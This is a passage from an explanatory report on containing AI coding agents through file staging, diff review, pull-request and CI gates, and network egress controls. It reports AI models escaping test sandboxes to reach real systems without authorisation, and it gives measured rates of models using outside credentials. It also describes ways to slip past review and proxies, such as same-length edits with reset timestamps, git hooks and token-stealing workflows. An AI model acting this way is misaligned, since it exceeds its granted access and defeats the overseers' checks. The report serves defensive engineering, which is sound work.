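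Nobody can list a channel that depends on an undiscovered flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

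Credentials, such as access tokens (text strings that a service accepts as a login), belong on the list. An agent that holds a credential can do anything the credential permits on another system without moving any files out of the sandbox.

Anthropic has tested how often its models use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 39% for the older Mythos 5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in a test with more than 1,800 scenarios.

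*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate test that gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something helpful outside, such as a credential. According to Faisal, recent models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but in only 0.6% to 1.6% they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The scenarios were deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards of released products, so these rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. Describing the sandbox and its rules in the models' instructions made them 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside.

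Such instructions don't change what a token permits, so each credential needs its own row listing everything its holder could do. If the support agent's database login can delete accounts, deletion belongs in the inventory even if no ticket calls for it. The company can shorten that row by issuing a narrower login. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic similarly gives the virtual machine a token with limited permissions for a single session. Revoking that token leaves the user's own login intact but doesn't undo what the agent has already done with the token.

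## Holding file changes until someone accepts them

File changes are among the easiest effects to hold for review. There are four main ways to keep the agent's version separate from the real one: copy the project, use Git, layer a second filesystem over the existing one, or write a filesystem for the purpose.

### Copies, worktrees and layers

The plainest method is to copy the project folder, point the agent at the copy and compare the two afterwards. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, timed this and several alternatives on a project of 1,000 files and 78 MB. Aegis is Zhao's own system for running coding agents on such copies. The times are in milliseconds:

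| Method | Mac (APFS) | Linux (btrfs) | Linux (ext4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy command | 205 | 9.9 | 30.6 |
| Copy that shares unchanged data | 99 | 9.7 | Not supported |
| Git worktree | 125 | 57 | 64 |
| Git clone | 382 | 69 | 107 |
| Aegis | 6.3 | 15.6 | 35.1 |

Copies that share unchanged data take almost no extra disk space until one side changes. On btrfs, the ordinary copy command already works this way. For a project this size, the choice of method hardly matters, since Zhao estimates that a model takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for each step. It would matter for a folder with hundreds of gigabytes.

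A copy doesn't protect anything outside the folder. The malicious build script could still edit the real `~/.bashrc` unless a sandbox stopped it. The original project may also change while the agent works, and then someone has to merge the two versions.

Git offers branches, which are named lines of commits, and worktrees, which are extra folders that each have one branch open. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* warns that branches alone don't separate edits made in a shared folder. Worktrees do, but according to Git's documentation, a worktree shares everything with the original repository except a few files of its own. An agent that can write to the shared part can therefore affect the developer's main folder. Zhong and colleagues point out that it can also delete the history needed to reverse its changes.

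A new worktree starts from a Git commit, so it lacks uncommitted work and any file that Git doesn't track. That keeps out some secrets, but a build may fail until the developer copies in the missing settings. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which describes another sandbox for agents, notes that a worktree duplicates every file whether or not the agent will change it, and that Git suits text better than large binary files.

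Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a stricter arrangement called clone mode. The agent works on a private clone inside a virtual machine, which can read the developer's repository but not write to it. No edit reaches the developer's machine until the developer fetches it. The drawback is that the developer can't watch edits appear in their own editor, as they could if the agent worked on the real folder through a direct mount.

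An overlay filesystem puts a writable layer on top of a read-only one. The first time a program writes to an existing file, the overlay copies the file into the upper layer and makes the change there. Deleting a file leaves a marker that hides the file underneath. An overlay can cover the whole disk, so it could hold the edit to `~/.bashrc` as well as the edits to the project.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command shell that accepts ordinary language, lists several drawbacks of holding changes in an overlay. Programs outside the overlay can't see the changes until someone accepts them. Changes to the special files that control a running Linux system don't take effect. If each command gets its own layer, the layers pile up, and every file lookup may have to search them all. Renaming a large file copies the whole file, as does changing one line of it on ext4,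 a common Linux filesystem. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a faster kind of overlay, reports that switching layers the usual way could mean restarting the agent's worker process, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds.

Gyawali and colleagues propose reversing the overlay, so that changes go straight to the real files and the old versions go into a separate layer. Other programs can then read the agent's changes immediately, and the user can undo them much later. Because this provides rollback rather than staging, a malicious line in `.bashrc` would be live until someone noticed it.

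Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a filesystem called BranchFS for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch of the files. BranchFS keeps the changes from the first branch accepted and invalidates the rest. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds and needs no administrator rights. But BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system's kernel, and Zhong and colleagues found that this made writing to a large file about 85% slower and added more than two minutes to a 20-second build.

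YoloFS runs inside the kernel, and its read and write speeds stay within 2% of the disk's normal speed. But the user has to install kernel code that supports only two versions of Linux.

### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the existing filesystem. Each command runs with YoloFS as the root of everything it can open, so no path leads around it. Three structures keep track of the changes:

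- The flat file store is a folder that holds the contents of every changed or new file, under a number instead of a name.
- The override tree is a map in memory from paths to contents. A path can lead to a staged file, to a file in the real filesystem, or to nothing. Any path without an entry leads to the real file as usual.
- The journal is a list on disk of every change to the tree, including what each path led to before.

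Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with six operations on a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`:

| Operation | What YoloFS does | What the agent then sees |
|---|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | Creates staged file 1 and points `a/x` to it | `a` with an empty `x`, `y` and `z` |
| Write to `a/x` | Writes into staged file 1, with no journal entry | `a` with the new `x`, `y` and `z` |
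| Delete `a/y` | Marks `a/y` as absent | `a` with the new `x` and `z` |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Points `a/y` to staged file 1 and marks `a/x` as absent | `a` with a new `y` and `z` |
| Create a folder `c` | Creates staged item 2, an empty folder | The same, plus an empty `c` |
| Move `a` to `c/b` | Points `c/b` to the real folder `a`, carries over the entries for `x` and `y`, and marks `a` as absent | `c/b` with the new `y` and `z` |

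On the disk, `a` still contains the original three files. YoloFS didn't copy `z` when its path changed, because moving a file only alters the map. An overlay would have copied it, which is slow if `z` is a large video.

For the review, a command-line program replays the journal and works out the net effect: the folder moved, `x` is gone and `y` has new contents. The summary doesn't show that the new `y` started out as `x`, but the journal still records the rename.

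The user can then commit the changes to the real filesystem, abort them or leave them for later. To commit, the program goes through the tree and puts each path into its final state, using temporary names where two files have swapped places. To abort, it clears the tree, the store and the journal. The agent can't commit or abort the changes itself. The kernel identifies the agent's processes by their root filesystem and rejects their requests to commit changes or alter permissions.

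The agent can undo its own work inside the staging area. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent later writes to a file staged before that marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the older version. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files it changed and can return to any earlier snapshot. Going back adds another marker and erases nothing, so the user can still inspect the abandoned changes and the agent can return to them.

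### Blocking reads before they happen

If an agent reads a secret, staging can't undo that. In Docker's clone mode, for example, the agent can't change the developer's repository, but it can read every file in it, including a `.env` file that contains passwords.

YoloFS controls reads with rules attached to paths. A rule can allow everything, deny everything, permit reading but not writing, ask before writing, or ask before any access. A path without a rule inherits the rule of the nearest folder above it that has one. A user might allow the project folder, deny `~/.ssh` and have YoloFS ask about the rest of the home directory.

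If the build script tries to open a file that falls under "ask", YoloFS pauses the script until the user answers. If no answer comes in time, YoloFS refuses the request. The user can turn the answer into a lasting rule, which takes effect at the next access. Many other mechanisms need these decisions in advance. Containers get their list of folders at launch, and Landlock, a restriction mechanism built into Linux, can tighten a running program's limits but not loosen them.

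Path rules depend on someone thinking of every path that matters. Zhao tested a sandbox that was modelled on those in Claude Code and Codex and blocked three well-known credential folders. Four of 10 attempts to read credentials still succeeded, because package managers and other tools keep theirs in files such as `.npmrc` and `.netrc`. On Linux, Aegis replaces the home directory with an empty one and puts back only the tools a build needs. All 10 attempts failed, including one on an invented folder called `custom_vault`. The Mac version of Aegis uses a list of forbidden paths, and it blocked that folder only because the list included it.

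Path rules can also fail when one file has two names. Docker warns that an agent can read and change a file outside a directly mounted workspace if the workspace contains a hard link to it, which is a second name for the same file.

### What happened when agents used YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command also did damage. For example, a clean-up script deleted the README, and a code checker deleted source files. In some projects the agent could read the script that caused the damage, while in others the cause was buried under several layers of scripts or inside a compiled program. The researchers gave the agent no hint to look for damage.

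Plain Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user first in the other. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, so Codex asked to run them outside it, in prompts that didn't reveal the damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the projects. In one, it saw that a formatting tool had deleted two documents, went back to the previous snapshot, read the script and concluded that it was destructive and not a legitimate formatter.

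In the other three, Claude Code accepted changes that resembled what the command was meant to do. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a repair tool reset two configuration files. YoloFS had only staged the changes, so the real files were intact and the user could still have rejected them.

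Nobody tested whether a real user would have done so. Someone who asked for a deployment might read "deleted: src/" and draw the same conclusion as the agent. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, which the researchers chose to make inspection easy. Three deleted files are easy to notice in a project that small, but much harder to notice among the thousands of files that a large build creates. The test also covered only damage to files. In the SABER tests, where some of the harm came from credentials sent elsewhere, letting the agent undo its file changes had no visible benefit.

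The second experiment measured how often agents interrupt their users. It consisted of 112 single operations, such as copying or deleting a file, on paths inside the project, outside it or reached through a link:

| | Success | Interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
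| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS interrupted the user less than half as often as Claude Code, but just as often as Codex, whose sandbox lets the agent write freely inside the project. Codex needed more tool calls because it tried each operation outside the project in the sandbox, failed, asked for permission and tried again. It also ran a different model, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

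The user in this experiment was a program that approved every request and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could. The count excludes the final review, which is when YoloFS requires most of the user's attention. But a YoloFS user could still discard edits at that point, whereas Codex's edits inside the project had already taken effect.

Zhao used logs of 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions to calculate how many approval prompts different rules would have produced. Asking before every change would have interrupted 53.3% of the calls, and a typical allowlist 28.5%. Having the agent work in a sandboxed copy, with an approval for each release, would have required prompts for 5.0%, or about 27 per session. The agents might have behaved differently if each set of rules had been in force during the sessions.

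### What a text diff leaves out

Code reviewers usually work from a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. The standard command, `git diff`, covers only files that Git tracks, so it omits new files that nobody has added to Git and files that the project tells Git to ignore, which often include passwords, installed packages and build output. The harness's own record of edits may miss these files too. Wang and Zheng note that Claude Code's file snapshots miss changes made by shell commands such as `npm install`.

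Git hooks are a more dangerous omission from the diff. They are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before each commit. They normally sit in the `.git` folder, which no diff covers. Collabnix's *Reviewing Agent Changes*, a workshop on Docker's sandboxes, has readers ask an agent to write a hook that prints a greeting. When the readers then make a commit outside the sandbox, the greeting appears. The agent's script has run on their own machine with their full privileges, because the sandbox shared the real project folder.

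Other files also run without anyone deliberately starting them. Docker lists build files, editor settings that launch tasks when a project opens, instructions for automated tests and the settings of AI tools. A diff can show changes to these files if Git tracks them, but they are easy to mistake for routine changes. Aegis keeps a list of such files and requires a person to approve any change to them, even if the user has already approved releases in general. In Zhao's test, Aegis referred all 10 attempts to sneak in such a change to a person. Zhao didn't test whether that person would have refused.

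A diff may also omit permissions. Git records whether a file is executable but not who can read it, so if the agent makes a private key readable by every user on the machine, the diff shows no change. The effect summaries that Gyawali and colleagues propose would include such details. For a binary file, such as a compiled program or an image, Git by default reports only that the two versions differ.

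Generated files cause the opposite problem, because the diff shows every change but is too long for anyone to read. In one of Zhong and colleagues' speed tests, which imitated a developer's work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS had more than 100,000 files to commit. Committing them added 3.5 seconds, but a person couldn't have reviewed them in a week. A gate can avoid most of this review by discarding the build output, releasing only the source files and rebuilding from them. The second build also needs a sandbox, since it runs the same dependencies.

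### Documents and spreadsheets

Line-by-line comparison doesn't work for most office files. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a staging system for folders that mix spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and text. Agents often search text extracted from such files but edit the originals, so the extracted text can become outdated. An agent might change cell B12 of a budget, then search the extracted text and find the old figure.

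StagedWorkspace prevents this with hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's exact contents. Each piece of extracted text is stored with the hash of the file it came from. If the file changes, the hashes no longer match, and the system marks the text as stale until it processes the file again.

For each proposed change, a journal records who made it, which file it affects and the hash of the accepted version it started from. If a colleague has since changed the accepted file, the proposal waits until someone reconciles the two versions. Otherwise a reviewer can accept the change, and the system can reverse it later.

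The diff compares text line by line, spreadsheets by row and cell, and presentations slide by slide. For word-processing documents, the reviewer sees a preview, and for other binary files, the versions before and after the change.

Even a cell-by-cell comparison can miss a change if it compares only the displayed values. If an agent replaces the formula for a total with its current result, the sheet looks the same, but the total will no longer update. Hua and colleagues note that extracted text can lose formulas, so the comparison has to use the original file.

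The test of the diffs used 57 file-editing tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work. The system recorded changes in every run but showed them to the agent before it submitted its work in only half of the runs. When the agent could see the diffs, average scores rose from 47.6 to 50.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, from 40.9 to 49.4 for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 48.1 to 51.9 for GPT-5.4 Nano. The sample is small, and the scores measure the quality of the finished work. The test is evidence that agents can use diffs to correct their own work. No person reviewed the diffs, so it does not show whether a human reviewer would catch a harmful edit.

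The larger tests in the same paper are about reading. On questions about a large archive, agents with both the extracted text and the original files scored 8.3 to 12.1 points higher than agents with only the originals.

### Releasing exactly what the reviewer saw

Whatever the format, what the gate releases must be exactly what the reviewer approved. That can fail if the agent keeps working during the review, or if the release step copies the whole folder instead of the files on the list. A gate can enforce the rule in four steps:

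1. Take a snapshot that the agent can't change.
2. Produce the diff from that snapshot, and record the hash of each file in it and of each real file it would replace.
3. After approval, check the hashes again and release only the listed changes, including any deletions and changes of permission.
4. If any hash differs, start a new review.

The last step is inconvenient when several people or agents work on the same project, because the real files keep changing. BranchFS avoids the problem by making the original files read-only while any branch exists, which also stops everyone else from working on them. Aegis instead compares the agent's version and the current real version with the version both started from, and merges edits that don't touch the same lines.

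Such a merge can still break the program. In one of Zhao's tests, one agent renamed a function while another added a call to the old name further down the file. No lines overlapped, so the merge went through, but the result didn't compile. Aegis caught all 10 cases of this kind when Zhao gave it a command to compile the merged version before release. Even if the merged file compiles, the reviewer hasn't read it unless the merge came before the review.

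Aegis also lets the user approve releases for a set period, such as an hour. In Zhao's calculation, these leases reduced the share of tool calls that needed a prompt from 5.0% to 1.1%. But during that period, Aegis releases changes without anyone looking at them, except for changes to files on its sensitive list.

Aegis follows the rule closely in how it detects changes. To save time, it doesn't read files whose size and modification time haven't changed. An agent could exploit this by replacing text with other text of the same length and resetting the time, and the edit wouldn't appear in the diff. But Aegis uses the same comparison to decide what to release, so the edit would stay in the copy. With a direct mount, it would already be in the real project.

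## Passing an agent's code through pull requests and tests

In a staging system, one person accepts changes to their own files. Code that a team shares has to pass more checks, and most teams already have a process for this. A developer works on a branch, then opens a pull request to propose adding it to the main version of the project. Automated tests run on the proposed code, colleagues read the diff, and someone merges it.

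Teams developed pull requests and tests for human authors, but the routine suits agents well. The branch is the staging area, and the merge is the commit point for the code itself. But before anyone has agreed to keep the new code, the push shows the branch to everyone who can read the repository, and the tests run the code.

### What GitHub's agent can't do alone

Copilot cloud agent is a coding agent that runs on GitHub's servers. A user assigns it a task, and it writes the code in a temporary environment, pushes it to a branch and opens a pull request. GitHub's *Application card* and *Review output from Copilot* describe its limits:

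| | What the agent can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Respond to users who can write to the repository | Respond to anyone else |
| Code | Push to one branch of one repository | Push to the main branch or to another repository |
| Secrets | Use those that someone has added to its own environment | Read the other secrets that the test system uses |
| Tests | Run tests in its temporary environment | Start the repository's own test workflows, unless a user approves or an administrator has waived approval |
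| Approval | Request a review | Use the requester's approval to meet the required number |

GitHub enforces these limits outside the model, so an agent that misreads its task or follows planted instructions still can't push to the main branch. Each commit names the person who started the task as co-author and links to the session log, where a reviewer can look up why the agent made a change.

The restriction in the last row prevents a developer from having the agent write a change and then being its only approver, which would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. It matters only if the repository requires approvals.

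As of September 2026, the second reviewer can also be an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot's review count as a required approval. It is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Copilot's approval lapses if someone pushes new commits. The announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot's own agent wrote. The application card still advises customers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them.

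GitHub's Agent Merge feature, which a user has to switch on, lets a Copilot session fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the repository's rules allow. If those rules accept an AI's approval, code can reach the main branch without any person having read it.

Some files need human review even when Copilot is allowed to approve other changes. GitHub recommends rules that require a human to review changes to agents' instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, and to the files that configure their tools. An administrator who lets Copilot approve changes to all text files because documentation seems harmless would also let it approve new instructions for later agents.

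### Tests that hold credentials

GitHub's test system, GitHub Actions, runs scripts called workflows that are stored in the repository. A workflow may also publish a package or deploy a website, so it often has access to passwords and tokens.

Suppose an agent opens a pull request with a test that sends every token it can find to an outside address. If the workflow starts automatically and has access to tokens, the test sends them out within minutes, while the pull request is still waiting for review. The agent's sandbox can't prevent this, because the test runs on another machine with its own credentials and network connections. Starting the workflow is therefore a separate outbound effect, with a commit point well before the merge.

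GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Workflows don't run until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". That person should first look especially closely at changes in `.github/workflows/`, the folder that defines what the workflows do.

Reviewers like to know whether the tests pass before they spend time on a change, but here the tests can't run until a reviewer has read the change and approved the run. In March 2026 GitHub gave administrators the option to skip this approval. GitHub warns on the settings page that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

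A team can avoid much of this trade-off by splitting the workflows. Compiling and basic tests can start immediately on a machine with no secrets and no permission to write to the repository, while jobs that need credentials wait for the review. The team should also check that workflows can't approve pull requests. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns that an attacker can otherwise write a workflow that approves the attacker's own change.

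Passing the tests shows only that the code does what the tests check, and the agent may have written those tests or edited an old one that was failing. Reviewers should read any changes to existing tests first, because those changes can alter what a pass means.

### When pull requests double

Required review works only if reviewers have time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

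| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in changed lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

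Careful review didn't get faster. Among pull requests that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge or closure in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which does not mean that the lost human review had been doing nothing.

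A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to remove that change instead of repairing it. If a developer fixes the fault in a new pull request, that counts as a bug fix, not a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They found that developers opened more fixes in the same repository soon after merging AI-authored code, but also more new features, by almost the same margin.

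Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has found yet, and people may find fewer of them when fewer people read the code. The count doesn't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain. It also doesn't measure how serious a fault was, which matters for containment. A change that leaked a token during testing and a change with a misspelled button label each count as one revert, if anyone reverts them.

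Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release. Among those who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits rose by 180% and pull requests by about 150%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing and launching.

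They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. A standard formula with that elasticity is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code arriving at a stage, H is the human effort there and Y is what comes out. The equal weights are only an illustration. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

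The release figures don't prove that reviewers are the bottleneck, because a team might be putting more merged changes into each release.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Studies of public repositories differ on how often maintainers accept agents' work, and much seems to depend on whose account submits it. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of them, more than half of those without further changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories where almost all the agent pull requests came from one agent, Devin. Those projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones.

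That gap in acceptance rates arises at the approval step. Once someone other than the author had approved a pull request, projects merged 95% of those from agents and 96% of those from humans. Without such an approval, they merged only 12% of the agents' pull requests but still merged 61% of the humans', usually because their authors merged them personally. In one repository, maintainers merged a deletion submitted under a human's name, while the same deletion stalled under a bot's. This suggests that these projects held bots to a rule that people could skip, so the lower acceptance rate isn't good evidence that agents write worse code.

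*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. It also cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, the work was duplicated, or builds and tests failed.

The share of agent changes merged without a human comment depends on how a study counts them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews on 71% of agents' pull requests, but only AI agents had reviewed 58% of those. About 30% of all the agents' pull requests in that study therefore had a recorded human review. Someone may have read the others without recording it.

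A comment posted from a person's account may not have been written by a person. *Merged, Not Measured* describes one project in which 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment posted from the maintainer's account and signed by "a crew of AI Agents". On 162 of those 220, it was the only outside comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less alarming review rates. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI had a formal review by another person, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific accounts. But human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, and the decline included code with no sign of AI.

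The evidence on speed is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. *On Autopilot?* found that pull requests written with AI closed faster than the rest. Both can be true, since pull requests that nobody reviews can close without waiting for a reviewer.

Code review was already imperfect before agents arrived. Bacchelli and Bird reported in 2013 that developers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that reviews found fewer than they expected and were often more useful for sharing knowledge. In 2014 McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects and linked low review coverage and participation to more defects after release. Larger changes attract more attention from reviewers, according to a 2018 study of Google cited by He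 and colleagues. All three studies date from before agents, when writing a large change took long enough to limit how many a reviewer received.

### The case for light merge gates

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that largely gave up human review. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, had Codex write a product of about a million lines and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review them but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, responded to their feedback and often merged the pull requests itself. If a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the merge.

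Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same practice would be irresponsible for a low-throughput team.

The disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Suppose a share p of changes is harmful, a reviewer catches a share r of those, a harmful change that gets through costs D on average, and each review costs w, including the delay. Review is worthwhile when

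p × r × D > w.

If 2% of changes are harmful, reviewers catch half of them and a review takes 20 minutes, then D has to exceed 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours of work. Many bugs in an internal tool do far less damage than that. An overloaded reviewer who approves without reading catches almost nothing, so r is close to zero and requiring review does little except delay changes. That is the best argument for Lopopolo's approach, given what happened at He and colleagues' company.

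The team had also worked to keep D small. Its product was an internal beta with some outside testers. Codex could start a separate copy of the application for each change and check its behaviour and logs. Automated rules enforced the structure of the code, and background agents looked regularly for deviations. The engineers had spent every Friday cleaning up deviations before they automated the work. Lopopolo gives no figures for defects or incidents, and says the team doesn't yet know whether the code will stay coherent over years.

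A large enough D overturns the calculation however fast the agents work. A later pull request can delete code that sent customer records to a stranger, but it can't get the records back. An attacker who plants a malicious dependency may need only one merge. Light gates are therefore defensible under fairly narrow conditions:

- Merging doesn't put the code in front of customers, because a separate release step comes later.
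- A later change can repair any damage the merged code could do before then, which rules out code that handles real secrets or can delete the only copy of something.
- Tests, monitoring or users will reveal a fault soon, and someone is responsible for fixing it.
- The agent can't weaken the checks that remain, such as required tests and the workflow files.
- Unreviewed code never runs with valuable credentials, including during the tests.

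Few repositories meet these conditions throughout, but many meet them in some parts of their code. A team can require a person to approve changes to login code, the database, dependencies and workflows, and let an agent merge a new chart on an internal dashboard once the tests pass.

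## Controlling what leaves over the network

A pull request can wait a day for review, but a network gate has to allow or block each request almost immediately, because a program that requests a web page usually can't continue until it gets the reply. The gate therefore relies mostly on rules written in advance. To build one, a team blocks all traffic except through one supervised route, lists the destinations the agent may reach, keeps credentials out of the environment and logs every request.

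### One way out

The block on traffic leaving the environment (egress) has to come from the operating system, a container or a virtual machine, because the agent isn't the only program that makes connections. In the build example, a dependency's build script opened the connection.

Permitted traffic then goes through a proxy, a program that receives each request, decides whether to forward it and passes back the reply. Many programs will use a proxy if configured to, but a malicious one can ignore the setting, so the proxy has to be the only route out. It also has to run where the agent can't stop or reconfigure it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code's sandbox has a single connection to a proxy outside it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside GitHub's test system, puts the agent in a container whose internet traffic has to pass through a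 firewall. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes the private network that connects the container to the firewall.

Looking up a site's name sends a request. If the environment can look up any name, text hidden in the name reaches whoever runs that domain, even if the proxy then refuses the connection. The proxy should therefore do the lookups itself, and only for permitted names.

The main products start from different defaults, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access* and *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and GitHub's *Network Permissions*:

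| | Access by default | Response to an unlisted destination | Limits beyond the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Off once the agent starts | Refuses it | Can restrict request methods |
| Codex on the user's machine | Off | Refuses it, if the user has turned on the proxy | Can restrict request methods |
| Claude Code's sandbox | No approved destinations | Asks the user, unless an administrator has ruled that out | Only with a custom proxy |
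| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure, such as package mirrors | Refuses it | Can restrict web addresses, if the firewall decrypts traffic |

Some of these settings can leave the network more open than the user expects. On the user's own machine, Codex has one setting that grants network access and another, `network_proxy`, that restricts it. Turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted access. If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox. An administrator can configure it to stop instead.

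A team also has to check that the block works. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models reached the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured, even though they had been told they had no access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on that one layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the setup before every cybersecurity evaluation and, by default, to permit only connections to the model's API, the interface programs use to send it requests. It has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

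### Writing the allowlist

GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* suggests starting with the default list and adding whatever the firewall log shows the agent needs. In its example, the firewall blocked three requests to npm and two to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The guide suggests adding the `node` and `python` groups, which each allow a set of related domains.

Such groups save work but can allow more than a project needs. Codex cloud's preset for common dependencies contains about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, where attackers can open accounts. The Miasma campaign sent stolen credentials to GitHub, so a rule that permits all of GitHub wouldn't have stopped it.

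The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In GitHub's list, `example.com` covers every subdomain, such as `files.example.com`. In Codex's local proxy, it covers only that exact name, while `*.example.com` covers the subdomains but not `example.com` itself. Someone who copies a list from one product to the other may allow or block destinations without noticing.

Addresses on the user's machine and the company's private network need their own rule, because services there often trust any connection from inside. Codex blocks these addresses by default, even when a permitted domain resolves to one. But an attacker who controls a permitted domain could change the address it resolves to between Codex's check and the connection. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends that anyone who expects such attacks also block these addresses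 at a lower level of the network.

### Looking inside a request

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only forwards it can read the name of the site but not the page, the content or what the request does. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted site in the visible part of a connection and still reach a different one.

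To inspect more, a proxy has to stand in for the website, decrypt the request, check it and encrypt it again for the real site. GitHub's firewall can do this, though the option is off by default, and Claude Code users can supply their own proxy to do it. But such a proxy has access to every password and private page that passes through it, and programs that accept only the real site's certificate stop working.

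A proxy that can read requests can also restrict their methods. Every web request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit data or DELETE to remove something. Codex cloud can refuse everything except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading. Codex's local proxy has a similar "limited" mode. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) notes that this mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose type of proxy connection, because the proxy can't detect whether an encrypted tunnel is used only for reading.

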